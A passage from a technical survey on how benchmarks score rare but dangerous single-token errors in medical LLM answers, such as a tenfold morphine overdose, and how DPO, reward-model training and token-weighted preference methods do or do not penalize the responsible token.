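The survey also gives limits on how much welfare a method can lose in the worst case. The possible loss grows as raters become more consistent, because inconsistent raters' mistakes give some information about how much better one answer is than the other. If raters sometimes choose the worse answer when the difference is small, their mistakes help show its size. A rater who always picks the better answer responds the same way to a tiny difference as to a huge one. Halpern and colleagues also describe remedies, such as asking each person for two comparisons or for the best of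 three answers, or recording how long a choice takes. These can recover much of the missing information, but only under further assumptions about how people's preferences are structured.

Disagreement between people probably matters little for a morphine overdose, because almost everyone who notices the error will prefer the correct dose. It matters more when an error endangers a minority, as in the isotretinoin example.

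### Scores that count harm

Some evaluations have experts rate how harmful each error could be, instead of asking raters how much they care. NOHARM, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, uses 100 cases based on real questions that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case, three physicians rated dozens of possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, on a scale from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 counts as a harmful error, and so does leaving out one rated 7 to 9. The most extreme ratings mark severe errors, which have a weight of 24, compared with 8 for moderate errors and 1 for mild ones.

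The main score combines the weighted share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate with the weighted share of appropriate actions that it recommended. Wu and colleagues also report the share of cases with a potentially severe error, which ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across the AI systems in their main analysis. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases.

More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Some of these may be technicalities, because the automatic grader often marked an action as missing if the model implied it without stating it. Even so, a model could improve its NOHARM score considerably by giving more complete advice, without correcting any wrong digits.

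The benchmark gives half credit for recommending the right drug at a different dose. A tenfold overdose could therefore count as half right, unless the experts had listed that dose separately as a harmful action. Severity weights help only if the scoring rules classify the error as severe.

OpenAI's HealthBench, a test with 5,000 medical conversations, subtracts points for harmful content. As Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues explain in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (2025), each conversation has its own list of criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points. An answer's score is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the maximum positive points available.

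Useful content can therefore offset a dangerous error in the score. Suppose the criteria for the morphine question offer 40 points for useful content and subtract 10 for a dangerous dose. A thorough answer that earns 36 points but gives the dangerous dose would score (36 − 10) / 40, or 65%. A brief answer that earns 24 points and gives the right dose would score 60% and lose. Negative totals also count as zero, so a harmful answer can never score lower than a useless one. In an example from Ravichandran and colleagues, a model advised on a hemophilia patient's uncontrolled bleeding without recommending emergency help. The answer earned 7 points for mentioning fluids and lost 10 for the omission, so its total of −3 became 0.

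### Looking at the worst answers

HealthBench also includes a measure of worst-case performance, often called worst-of-$k$. Testers collect several answers to each question, take the lowest score in every possible group of $k$ answers, and average those scores across all groups and questions. If nine of 10 answers to the morphine question score 90% and the overdose scores 0%, the ordinary average is 81%. The worst-of-5 score is 45%, because half of all groups of five contain the overdose, and the worst-of-10 score is 0%.

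*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that worst-case scores on HealthBench are about a third lower than average ones. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) introduced a similar test with 2,069 questions in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*. The journal version, *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness*, reports worst-of-k scores for 60 of the questions. At $k = 10$, the scores of Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-235B fell by two thirds. The score of MedGPT, a medical model, fell by only one third, but some of the researchers work for the company that makes it.

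These drops show how much a model's answers to the same question vary, which a test with one answer per question can't measure. They don't show how many of the low-scoring answers were dangerous, since an answer may score low for being short or incomplete.

Worst-of-k also works better for some errors than others. If the overdose has a 2% chance of appearing in any one answer, a group of 10 answers will contain it 18% of the time, about nine times as often as a single answer. But some wrong tokens have a probability close to 100%, as Ko and colleagues found in mathematics. Those errors appear in nearly every answer, so drawing more answers adds nothing. Repeated answers also can't reveal an error on a question that isn't in the test.

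A compromise is to average the worst results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports both an AI agent's single worst run and the mean of its worst 20%. This mean is less sensitive to one outlier, but it also dilutes rare failures. If one of 1,000 runs is a disaster, it is averaged with 199 other runs.

*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) rates the severity of six kinds of risky language in medical answers, such as doses and instructions to stop a drug. It scores each answer by its highest severity rating instead of the sum, so good advice about breathing can't make up for a dangerous instruction. But the ratings measure how much harm a statement could do if a patient acted on it, whether or not it is correct, so they don't count errors. Doshi then averages the scores over all answers, which hides rare cases.

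### Lessons from translation

Researchers in machine translation, where a small word can also change the meaning of a text, have weighted errors by severity for years. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators mark every error in thousands of translated passages. The penalty was 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error, 1 for any other minor error and 5 for a major error. A missing comma usually matters little, but leaving it out of "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning, so that counted as a major error.

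In the official ratings of a 2020 competition, one human translation from English to German came last out of 10, behind seven machine translations. Under the new scoring, it came third, behind only the two other human translations. Having experts read the text carefully probably contributed more to this change than the weights did. When professional translators rated each passage from 0 to 6, without marking errors, the same three human translations came out on top.

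Freitag and colleagues left out a category that many similar schemes include: critical errors, which are worse than major ones. They felt that its definition depended too much on context and that raters would disagree about it. Other schemes keep it, with very different effects:

- *MQM-APE* (2024) gives a critical error 25 points and a minor error 1. A passage can lose at most 25 points, so one critical error gives it the lowest possible score.
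- *LQM* (2026) uses the same weights but divides the total by the number of words. One critical error in a 400-word text lowers the score from 100 to 93.75.
- *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) rates errors from 1 to 4 and adds them up. Four slight changes in wording cost as much as one that leaves the translation unfaithful.

Dividing an error's penalty by the answer's length is risky for single-token failures. The morphine overdose would lower the score of a 400-word answer by about 6 points and that of an 800-word answer by about 3, even though the baby would get the same dose.

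### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose testers find these errors in 1,000 answers from each of two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 100 | 260 |
| Severe errors | 10 | 2 |
| Penalty if all errors count equally | **110** | 262 |
| Penalty if a severe error counts 4 times as much | **140** | 268 |
| Penalty if a severe error counts 24 times as much | 340 | **308** |
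| Penalty if a severe error counts 100 times as much | 1,100 | **460** |

Model A has the lower penalty, shown in bold, under the first two rules, and model B has it under the others. The ranking changes when a severe error counts as much as 20 minor ones. FACET's scale has a ratio of 4 to 1, which favors model A, and NOHARM's ratio of 24 to 1 favors model B.

Real rankings can be just as sensitive to scoring rules. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), the medical model KMed-31B led GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 on the hardest HealthBench questions before scores were corrected for length. The correction subtracted about 0.8 points for every 100 characters over 2,000. KMed-31B's answers averaged about 4,100 characters, and its score fell to 25, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 41 and Claude Opus 5 at 32.

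Wu and colleagues and Freitag and colleagues both chose their weights by trying many combinations and looking for ones that gave stable rankings, rather than by using data on how much harm each kind of error does. Freitag and colleagues also considered how well the weights told systems apart. Stability is useful because a ranking shouldn't change with every new sample, but seeking it may give rare severe errors too little weight. If one severe error counted as much as 1,000 minor ones, a handful of errors would decide the ranking, and a new sample could easily reverse it. Researchers looking for stable rankings will tend to reject such weights, even if they describe the harm accurately.

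### The case for win rates

Win rates are easy to collect because an LLM judge can compare two models on almost any set of prompts, and nobody has to define the possible errors in advance. NOHARM needed 12,747 physician ratings to cover 100 cases. Its other 1,000 tasks are variations on those cases, so they add little evidence about errors that depend on the medical question itself.

Win rates also measure overall usefulness. A model that refused every question would never write a wrong dose, but it would lose almost every comparison with a helpful model. A score that counted only wrong statements would rank it first. NOHARM avoids this by counting omissions, but only for the actions on its experts' lists. For everyday questions, where no answer is dangerous and people mostly agree on what is better, the number of wins is a reasonable guide to quality. Halpern and colleagues note that training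 on comparisons has worked well on such tasks.

Severity ratings are also imperfect because judges often disagree about them. In Doshi's study, three LLM judges agreed fairly well on the severity of explicit doses but much less on language that required clinical judgment.

A developer can avoid the argument about weights by reporting severe errors separately. A result such as "60% win rate, no overdoses in 3,000 dose questions" shows that people prefer the model more often than not and that its overdose rate on similar questions is probably below one in 1,000. The developer can then set a limit on severe errors that applies however often the model wins. Ontario's scoring of AI scribes had no such limit.

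## Does preference training penalize the wrong token too little?

Preference training penalizes a wrong digit strongly when the two answers being compared differ only in that digit. When the answers are separate attempts at the same question, the digit accounts for a tiny part of the update. More data can make up for this weak penalty, but only if raters notice the error often enough. If they don't, training can make the wrong digit more likely.

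### The DPO loss

DPO is the easiest method to examine because its formula shows how each token enters the update. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, *Direct Preference Optimization* defines the loss as

$$L=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta),\qquad \Delta=\ln\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability under the model being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy of it from before DPO, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The margin $\Delta$ starts at 0 and grows as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. A higher $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the frozen copy.

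The logarithm turns the product of token probabilities into a sum, so the update has one term per token:

$$-\nabla L=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\left[\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})-\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi(y^-_t\mid x,y^-_{<t})\right]$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, the change to the model's parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The update is meant to make every token of the preferred answer more likely and every token of the rejected answer less likely. The same coefficient, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, multiplies every term. With $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.05 at the start and about 0.005 once $\beta\Delta$ reaches 3. The coefficient depends on how well the model already separates the two answers, not on which token is wrong or how dangerous that token is.

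The terms themselves differ in size. A token with probability $p$ has its score raised or lowered in proportion to $1-p$. Call this amount the push. A word with a probability of 99% gets a push of 0.01, and a word with a probability of 2% gets a push of 0.98. (This is a simplification, because tokens share the model's parameters and changing one score also changes others.)

### Two answers that differ by one digit

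Suppose a rater prefers the morphine answer with "0.5 mg" to an otherwise identical answer with "5 mg". Both answers have the same words in the same context before the dose, so the terms for those words cancel exactly.

At the dose, the update adds the term for "0" and subtracts the term for "5", which leaves a push of 1 up on the score for "0" and 1 down on the score for "5", whatever their probabilities were. If "0" had a probability of 98% and "5" had 2%, raising the first score by half a point and lowering the second by the same amount would cut the probability of the overdose to about 0.7%.

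After the dose, the two answers use the same words again, but in different contexts. Suppose "slowly" has a probability of 95% after the correct dose and 90% after the overdose. The preferred answer pushes it up by 0.05 and the rejected answer pushes it down by 0.10. The model becomes slightly less likely to write "slowly", although the word is right in both answers.

A push of 0.05 on a later word is small compared with the push of 1 on the digit, but there may be 350 later words. Their combined push is larger than the digit's if the dose changes their probabilities by more than about 0.3 percentage points on average. The change is probably smaller than that for most words, since a word like "slowly" is appropriate at any dose.

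Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* that one DPO step makes the correct token more likely but makes later tokens in the preferred answer less likely. The probabilities of tokens before the two answers differ stay the same. The proof assumes that the model gives each later token at least as high a probability after the correct token as after the wrong one. It also assumes that each token's probabilities can be adjusted directly, which isn't possible in a real network.

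They then tested the idea by training GPT-2 small to label the mood of short statements such as "1 week to my Birthday!" The preferred answer became more likely when the two answers were just "Positive" and "Negative", but less likely when both answers continued with the same words. The drop was larger when the shared ending was longer.

The same experiment suggests that dilution is limited in a minimal pair. The gradients for "positive" and "negative" pointed in partly opposite directions, so subtracting one from the other strengthened the contrast. The gradients for identical words pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity close to 1 for some words, so they largely canceled when subtracted. If two gradients have equal length and a cosine similarity of 0.95, their difference is about a third as long as either one.

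### Two separately written answers

Most preference pairs are not minimal pairs. If a model writes two 400-token answers to the same question, they may differ from the first word. Almost no terms cancel exactly, so the update has about 800 terms, and the wrong digit is only one of them, or 0.125%.

Counting terms understates the penalty on a wrong word that the model was unlikely to choose. If the average word has a probability of 80%, the average push is 0.2, and the pushes on all 800 words add up to 160. An overdose digit with a probability of 2% gets a push of 0.98, or about 0.6% of the total. That is five times its share by count, but more than 99% of the update still goes to other words. Much of the update makes the rejected answer's correct instructions about breathing less likely.

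The penalty is far weaker when the model gives the error a high probability. If "5" has a probability of 99%, the push against it is only 0.01, or 0.006% of the total. A preferred answer with the correct "0" would help much more, because that digit would get a push of about 0.99. But a model like this rarely writes the correct dose, so the preferred answer would usually have to come from another source. The same error gets the full push of 1 in a minimal pair.

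Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TAB-PO*, call this problem gradient dilution. They divide the terms after the first difference into those for critical tokens and those for all other tokens:

$$\nabla L \propto -(G_{\text{critical}}+G_{\text{other}})$$

If critical tokens are rare, most terms belong to $G_{\text{other}}$. Having more terms does not necessarily make $G_{\text{other}}$ larger, because its terms may be small or cancel each other.

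Their measurements provide some direct evidence. When they trained models to turn patients' messages and scientific texts into structured records, a visible part of the update from DPO and its variants went to punctuation and field names. Critical tokens made up 20.0% of the patient records and 13.4% of the scientific ones. One digit in a 400-token answer is only 0.25% of it, so its training signal could be diluted much more, but the study did not test ordinary prose.

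Training on many pairs partly corrects the dilution. "Slowly" should appear about as often in preferred answers as in rejected ones, so its pushes roughly cancel. If raters notice wrong doses, those doses appear mostly in rejected answers, and the pushes against them add up. A rare error may not appear often enough for the pushes against it to add up.

### How correct answers can become less likely

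DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall while a correct token becomes less likely. Fodeh and colleagues call this preferred-token erosion. If $\delta_t$ is the change in a token's log-probability after an update, the margin changes by

$$\sum_t\delta_t^+-\sum_t\delta_t^-$$

Suppose the probability of the "0" in the preferred answer falls from 98% to 90%, which lowers the margin by 0.085, while that of a clumsy phrase in the rejected answer falls from 50% to 25%, which raises the margin by 0.693. If nothing else changes, the margin grows by 0.61 and the loss falls. Yet the overdose may now be five times as likely, because the probability of a token other than "0", such as "5", has risen from 2% to 10%.

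Yuan and colleagues show when this happens to a whole answer. Let $g^+$ and $g^-$ be the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. After one small step, for some positive number $C$,

$$\text{change in }\ln\pi(y^+)\approx C\left(\|g^+\|^2-g^+\!\cdot g^-\right)$$

$$\text{change in }\ln\pi(y^-)\approx C\left(g^+\!\cdot g^--\|g^-\|^2\right)$$

Suppose the preferred answer's gradient has length 10, the rejected answer's has length 12, and their cosine similarity is 0.95. Then $g^+\!\cdot g^-$ is 114, so the preferred answer's log-probability changes by $-14C$ and the rejected answer's by $-30C$. Both answers become less likely, although the margin grows by $16C$. If the lengths are swapped, both become more likely, including the dangerous answer that was rejected. When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of Reddit posts, DPO tended to lower both log-probabilities.

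The loss sets no minimum probability for the preferred answer. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a simplified model that can set each answer's probability separately, when each answer appears in only one pair. The loss reaches its minimum when the rejected answers' probabilities fall to zero, as long as the preferred answers keep some probability, however small. Nearly all the probability can move to answers that no rater has seen. The setting $\beta$ can slow this down but can't prevent it. Real models have less freedom to set probabilities separately, and developers stop training early, so the proof shows what the loss allows but doesn't predict what usually happens.

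Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, examined where the lost probability goes. They trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, with one-word answers:

| Model | Preferred and rejected words | Probability of the preferred word | Words with other meanings that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% → 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% → 44% | "Yes", "Yeah" |
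| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% → 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The table gives the largest drop during training, averaged over ten runs. Some of the probability went to harmless variants, such as "No" with a leading space. But "No" and "Never" also have similar internal representations. Subtracting one from the other removes much of the negative meaning they share, and what remains can point toward "Yes". A contrast between two tokens can therefore change the scores of other tokens too. This is worrying for safety warnings, which often depend on words like "not" and "never". The experiment did not test digits.

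The effect can also be large with full answers. When Razin and colleagues used preference training to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations prevented the drop. A minimal pair gives the clearest signal about a wrong digit, but its two answers may be similar enough to cause this side effect.

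A fall in the preferred answer's probability is harmless if that probability moves to other wordings with the correct dose. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, point out that developers often train a model to copy the preferred answers before they apply DPO. This makes those exact answers unusually likely at the start of DPO, so their probability should fall on average as the model moves away from that starting point.

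### When raters miss the error

So far, the overdose has always been in the rejected answer. Now suppose raters catch the error 20% of the time and then choose the correct answer. When they miss it, the dangerous answer wins 70% of comparisons because it is more polished. It wins this share overall:

$$0.2\times 0+0.8\times 0.7=56\%$$

In 100 comparisons, training makes the wrong digit more likely 56 times and less likely 44 times, so it reinforces the digit on average. The dangerous answer would lose most comparisons only if raters caught the error more than about 29% of the time.

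A small majority preferring the dangerous answer can make the model much more likely to write it. If DPO fits these results exactly, $\beta\Delta$ is $\ln(56/44)$, or 0.24, in favor of the dangerous answer. With $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the dangerous answer over the correct one grow elevenfold. A model that used to write the dangerous answer once for every 49 correct ones would now write it once for every four or five. With $\beta=0.5$, the odds grow only 1.6-fold. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would only estimate the 56% more precisely.

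However, the dangerous answer wins because of its polish, and other comparisons can separate the effect of polish from that of the error. The dangerous answer would win 40% of comparisons against an equally polished correct answer (half of the 80% in which raters miss the error), and 24% against a more polished one. If errors are equally common in polished and plain answers, dangerous answers win 40% overall, so training discourages the wrong digit.

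The wrong digit therefore gains on average only if it appears mostly in answers that raters like for other reasons. This is plausible because longer answers tend to win comparisons and have room for more numbers that could be wrong. An answer that gives an exact dose may also look more helpful than one that tells the nurse to check with a pharmacist.

### One score for the whole answer

Reinforcement learning with a reward model has a similar problem with blame, because the only score comes at the end of the answer. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the tokens before the end get no direct score for quality, only an adjustment that keeps the model close to its starting point. Leaving out that adjustment, the simplest update for an answer with score $R$ is

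$$(R-b)\sum_t\nabla\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

where $b$ is the average score of answers to the same question. If an overdose gives an answer a below-average score, the update lowers the probability of every word in it, including the correct ones.

Averaging over many answers isolates the digit. Suppose the model writes 1,000 answers to the morphine question, and 20 contain the overdose. Correct answers score 1 and overdoses score 0, so the average is 0.98. Each correct answer gets a credit of 0.02 and each overdose gets −0.98. These are the totals for three tokens:

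| Token | Where it appears | Total credit |
|---|---|---|
| "slowly" | All 1,000 answers | 980 × 0.02 − 20 × 0.98 = 0 |
| "0" in the dose | 980 correct answers | +19.6 |
| "5" in the dose | 20 overdoses | −19.6 |

Small samples are worse at separating the harmful token from harmless ones. If training uses eight answers at a time, 85% of the groups contain no overdose, so they provide no evidence against "5". When one answer does contain the overdose, any harmless word that appears only in that answer is penalized as much as the digit.

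Scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the dose. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 1 point, and an overdose lowers the score by 1 point. Estimating that drop with a standard error of a quarter of a point would take 16 overdoses. If 2% of answers contain an overdose, the model would have to write about 800 answers to produce 16, and if one in 1,000 does, about 16,000. If the model writes "5" almost every time, nearly all the answers get the same low score and there is little to learn from.

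Many systems reduce this problem with a value function, which predicts the final score from an unfinished answer. If the prediction drops as soon as "5" appears, that token gets most of the penalty. This works only if the value function has learned that the dose is dangerous.

### What a good score can do

Gradient dilution can slow training down, but it doesn't change the best possible result. *Direct Preference Optimization* gives the best policy for a whole-answer score $r$, when training also penalizes moving too far from the original model:

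$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If the overdose scores 1 point less than the correct answer and $\beta=0.1$, its odds fall by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Odds of 1 to 49 become roughly 1 to a million. The number of harmless words in the answer makes no difference. But if both answers get the same score, the odds stay at 1 to 49 however long training continues.

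Fisch and colleagues proved that training can reach this best policy by matching differences between whole-answer scores. The proof requires a known score and training data that covers every possible answer, which no developer has. Even so, it shows that scoring whole answers doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning to avoid one wrong digit.

Tasks with checkable answers come closer to having a known score. If a program accepts only 0.5, an answer of 5 gets no points, however good the explanation. The error gets the full penalty, but the score doesn't identify which token caused it. Developers could turn some dose questions into tasks like this, but much medical advice has no single correct answer for a program to check.

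There is also a case that DPO can find the responsible token. Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO can be read as learning a reward for each token:

$$r_t=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

"From r to Q*: Your Language Model is Secretly a Q-Function" proves that the token rewards implied by direct preference optimization (DPO) can represent any set of token rewards that fits the whole-answer preferences. In its experiments, a model with 2.8 billion parameters was trained on comparisons of whole summaries. In one test, a correct summary described a job offer of 38k for an entry-level position. When these details were changed to 250k and a management position, the learned rewards singled out both errors and hardly changed for other words.

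This hand-picked example is encouraging, but it has no measured success rate. The model also had the original post to check the salary against, whereas a model giving a dose from memory has nothing to check it against.

The learned rewards may not be stable either. *Se-DPO* (2026) found that they shift during training, and that the highest-ranked tokens at earlier stages only partly overlap with those at the end. In a separate run that learned explicit credit for each token, 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

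*TokenRatio* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) argues that whole-answer labels credit each token only indirectly, so a model can improve overall without making the best choice at every step. In ordinary preference data, though, the preference for one answer over another may rarely depend on a single token. *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to assign a reward to each token in a set of instruction-following answers. In the preferred answers, the top 35.6% of tokens held 80% of the reward. That is uneven, but much less concentrated than in the morphine case, where one digit decides whether the answer is safe.

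### What is proved, measured and conjectured

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| DPO applies one coefficient to every token's term | Proved |
| In a minimal pair, DPO contrasts the wrong token directly with the right one | Proved |
| DPO can make preferred answers less likely | Proved in simplified models and measured in real ones |
| DPO spends part of its update on tokens that don't matter | Measured for structured records |
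| Whole-answer scores can't teach a model to avoid one wrong digit | Disproved for a score that registers the error, given enough data |
| Preference training makes dangerous digits more common in real use | Conjecture |

To test the last claim directly, researchers could have raters compare answers with and without wrong doses, train a model on their choices, and count its dosing errors before and after. They could then repeat the training with every wrong dose labeled as wrong. If the errors fell only in the second run, the main problem would be errors the raters missed. If they stayed common in both runs, dilution would be a more likely cause.

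## Which training methods put the penalty on the right token?

Training puts the penalty on the right token most reliably when something outside the model, such as an answer key or a program, has already located the error. Methods that estimate which token is critical from the model's own probabilities or gradients have also beaten ordinary DPO, but some would miss a wrong dose or weaken the penalty on it. Nearly all the tests used mathematics, data extraction or general benchmarks. None of the studies described here counted rare dangerous errors before and after training.

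### Planting errors in correct answers

The simplest way to get a minimal pair is to take a correct answer and break it. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, did this for mathematics with a method called RISE. They had found that about three quarters of Qwen2-7B's mistakes on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, were slips inside an otherwise sensible step, such as a miscalculation or a dropped term. RISE has four steps:

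1. The model writes five solutions to each problem. An answer key shows which are right, and the researchers keep one correct and one incorrect solution.
2. The same model damages each step of the correct solution by replacing, swapping or deleting something. It changes about ten tokens per step, and a filter discards versions that differ too much from the original.
3. DPO trains the model to prefer a correct step to its damaged copy, given the correct steps before it. The training also includes the pair of complete solutions.
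4. If a correct text becomes less likely than it was before training, as can happen with minimal pairs, an extra term in the loss pushes its probability back up.

RISE raised Qwen2-7B's score on MATH from 52.2% to 59.9% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 48.3% to 51.0%. Models with 70 and 72 billion parameters gained only 1.0 to 1.4 points. For Qwen2-7B, ordinary DPO on the complete solutions came within 1.8 points of RISE, so the steps with planted errors supplied less than a quarter of the gain. Using more than one such step per problem made this model worse.

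Xu and colleagues also counted the types of error before and after training. GPT-4o identified the first mistake in each wrong solution and its type, and a manual check confirmed its answer in 46 of 50 cases. RISE reduced two of the planted error types, wrong substitutions and dropped terms, but ordinary DPO did not. Other errors, mostly misunderstandings of the problem, became more common with both methods. A similar change in medicine, with fewer wrong doses but more wrong diagnoses, might not be an improvement.

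Planting errors is easy in mathematics because changing almost any number in a correct step makes the step wrong. In a medical answer, changing "15 minutes" to "20 minutes" may do no harm, and a random change to a dose may leave it within the normal range. Someone would have to check that each planted error really was an error. Xu and colleagues did not test RISE in medicine, law or finance.

*SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to general chatbot answers. A model rewrote good answers to include factual mistakes, faulty logic or made-up details. The researchers trained on these with KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from answers labeled good or bad and doesn't need pairs. They tested four models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and compared SeaPO with KTO on the original rejected answers. Qwen2.5-7B's average over seven benchmark scores rose from 64.3 to 65.7 with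 the original rejected answers and to 70.2 with the planted errors. One of the largest gains was on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Llama 3 8B also improved on TruthfulQA, but its score on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, fell from 68.5 to 62.9.

Rao and colleagues also varied how many errors each rejected answer contained, with these results for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Rejected answers | Average score | MATH | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
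|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 64.3 | 47.2 | 72.5 |
| Few errors | 66.4 | 57.3 | 64.4 |
| A medium number | 67.4 | 56.7 | 67.6 |
| Many errors | 68.5 | 56.6 | 70.8 |
| Almost entirely wrong | 64.4 | 53.3 | 62.1 |

Answers with few errors helped less on average than answers with many, which casts some doubt on the idea that a single wrong token makes the best training pair. The pattern wasn't consistent even within mathematics, where few errors gave the best score on MATH but left the GSM8K score eight points below where it started. An average over general benchmarks is also a poor guide to one kind of dangerous error, and Rao and colleagues did not choose any of their planted errors for being dangerous.

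### Using the errors a model really makes

Training on a planted error does little if the model would never have made that error. If a model sometimes writes "5 mg" for "0.5 mg" but never "0.7 mg", a pair that contrasts "0.5 mg" with "0.7 mg" mostly lowers a probability that is already close to zero.

TAB-PO, which Fodeh and colleagues developed to counter gradient dilution, bases its rejected outputs on the model's own mistakes. The task is to turn text into structured data, for example by labeling each phrase in a patient's message. After ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers run the model on held-out examples and count how often it mistakes each label for each of the others. To make a rejected output, they take a correct one, pick a label that the model often gets wrong and swap in one of its usual mistakes. If the model has confused label A with B 30 times and with C 10 times, B replaces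 A about three times as often as C does. The rest of the output stays the same. In other pairs, the rejected output leaves out a record, adds a false one or changes a link between records. Experts supplied 40% of the pairs, based on ambiguities they had found while reviewing human labels.

TAB-PO also adds a penalty for every token in the correct output that has a probability below 87%. The penalty is off if the model gives the "0" in the morphine dose a probability of 98%, but at 1% it pushes the probability up with almost full force. It therefore helps most when the model is confident in the wrong token, which ordinary DPO pushes against only weakly.

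Fodeh and colleagues tested TAB-PO on six Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, using patients' messages and scientific abstracts. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. TAB-PO beat the best of six rival methods, including DPO, in 39 of 42 comparisons. On links between scientific terms, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50.6 after fine-tuning, 51.1 after DPO and 56.6 after TAB-PO.

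The protection for uncertain tokens was essential. When the researchers lowered its threshold from 87% to 25%, one model's score for the main labels in patients' messages fell from 80.5 to 61.6. The choice of errors mattered less. Replacing the model's own confusions with errors chosen by experts lowered the score by 0.75 points on patients' messages and 1.26 on scientific abstracts.

To train Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in 2024, Microsoft searched for the exact token at which an answer goes wrong. Its method, Pivotal Token Search, estimates the chance of success at different points in an answer, much as Ko and colleagues did for cliff tokens. Where the chance changes sharply between two points, the search divides the text between them and repeats the test until it reaches a single token. Each training pair contains two continuations of the same opening text, one token that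 raises the chance of success and one that lowers it. Because the pair ends there, training doesn't lower the probability of harmless words that come after the error.

Like Cliff-DPO, this search needs questions whose answers a program can check, and it would miss a wrong dose that the model has already learned.

In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained models without rejected answers. They told models how to write their reasoning, for example only in capital letters or without commas. When the text broke the instruction, an editor changed as little as possible at the first violation, and the model continued from the corrected text. They repeated this until the whole text complied. The editor was a program for simple rules and GPT-5 for the others. Training raised the probability of only the corrected tokens, on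 average fewer than two per correction, while a separate term kept the rest of the text close to what the original model would write.

| Training of Qwen3-32B | Followed instructions | Followed new kinds of instruction | Olympiad mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Copying the whole corrected text | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Reinforcement learning with one score per answer | 64% | 30% | 60% |
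| Copying GPT-5's answers | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| Corrected tokens only, fixed set of corrections | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Corrected tokens only, new corrections during training | 97% | 34% | 59% |

The gap between 40% and 87% is the best evidence in these studies that it matters which tokens the training targets. Both methods used the same corrected texts, but one trained on every token and the other only on the corrections. The term that kept the model close to the original doesn't explain the gap, because training only on the corrections still did better without that term.

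An editor can detect a comma or a lower-case letter from the text alone, but correcting "5 mg" requires knowing the right dose. Another experiment points to the same difficulty. Yakovleva and colleagues trained the model to draft an answer, review it against a requirement and revise it. Of 631 drafts that broke a requirement, the model flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions worked. It therefore fixed about one in nine faulty drafts, mainly because it did not flag most of them.

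### Giving critical tokens more weight

Developers can also keep the same pairs and change how much each token counts. Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) did this in PVminerLLM2, a set of models that label patients' messages. The score of an output is a weighted sum over its tokens:

$$s_\pi(y)=\sum_t w_t\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

The loss is the same as in DPO, but with weighted scores:

$$L=-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta_w),\qquad \Delta_w=\big[s_\pi(y^+)-s_\pi(y^-)\big]-\big[s_{\text{ref}}(y^+)-s_{\text{ref}}(y^-)\big]$$

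Each token's weight depends on its role in the output. Tokens in a main label get a weight of 2, those in a more specific label 3, and those in the supporting quotation 1.5. Brackets, field names and other formatting get 0. The researchers double the weight of tokens that differ between the two outputs, then scale the weights so that the nonzero ones average about 1.

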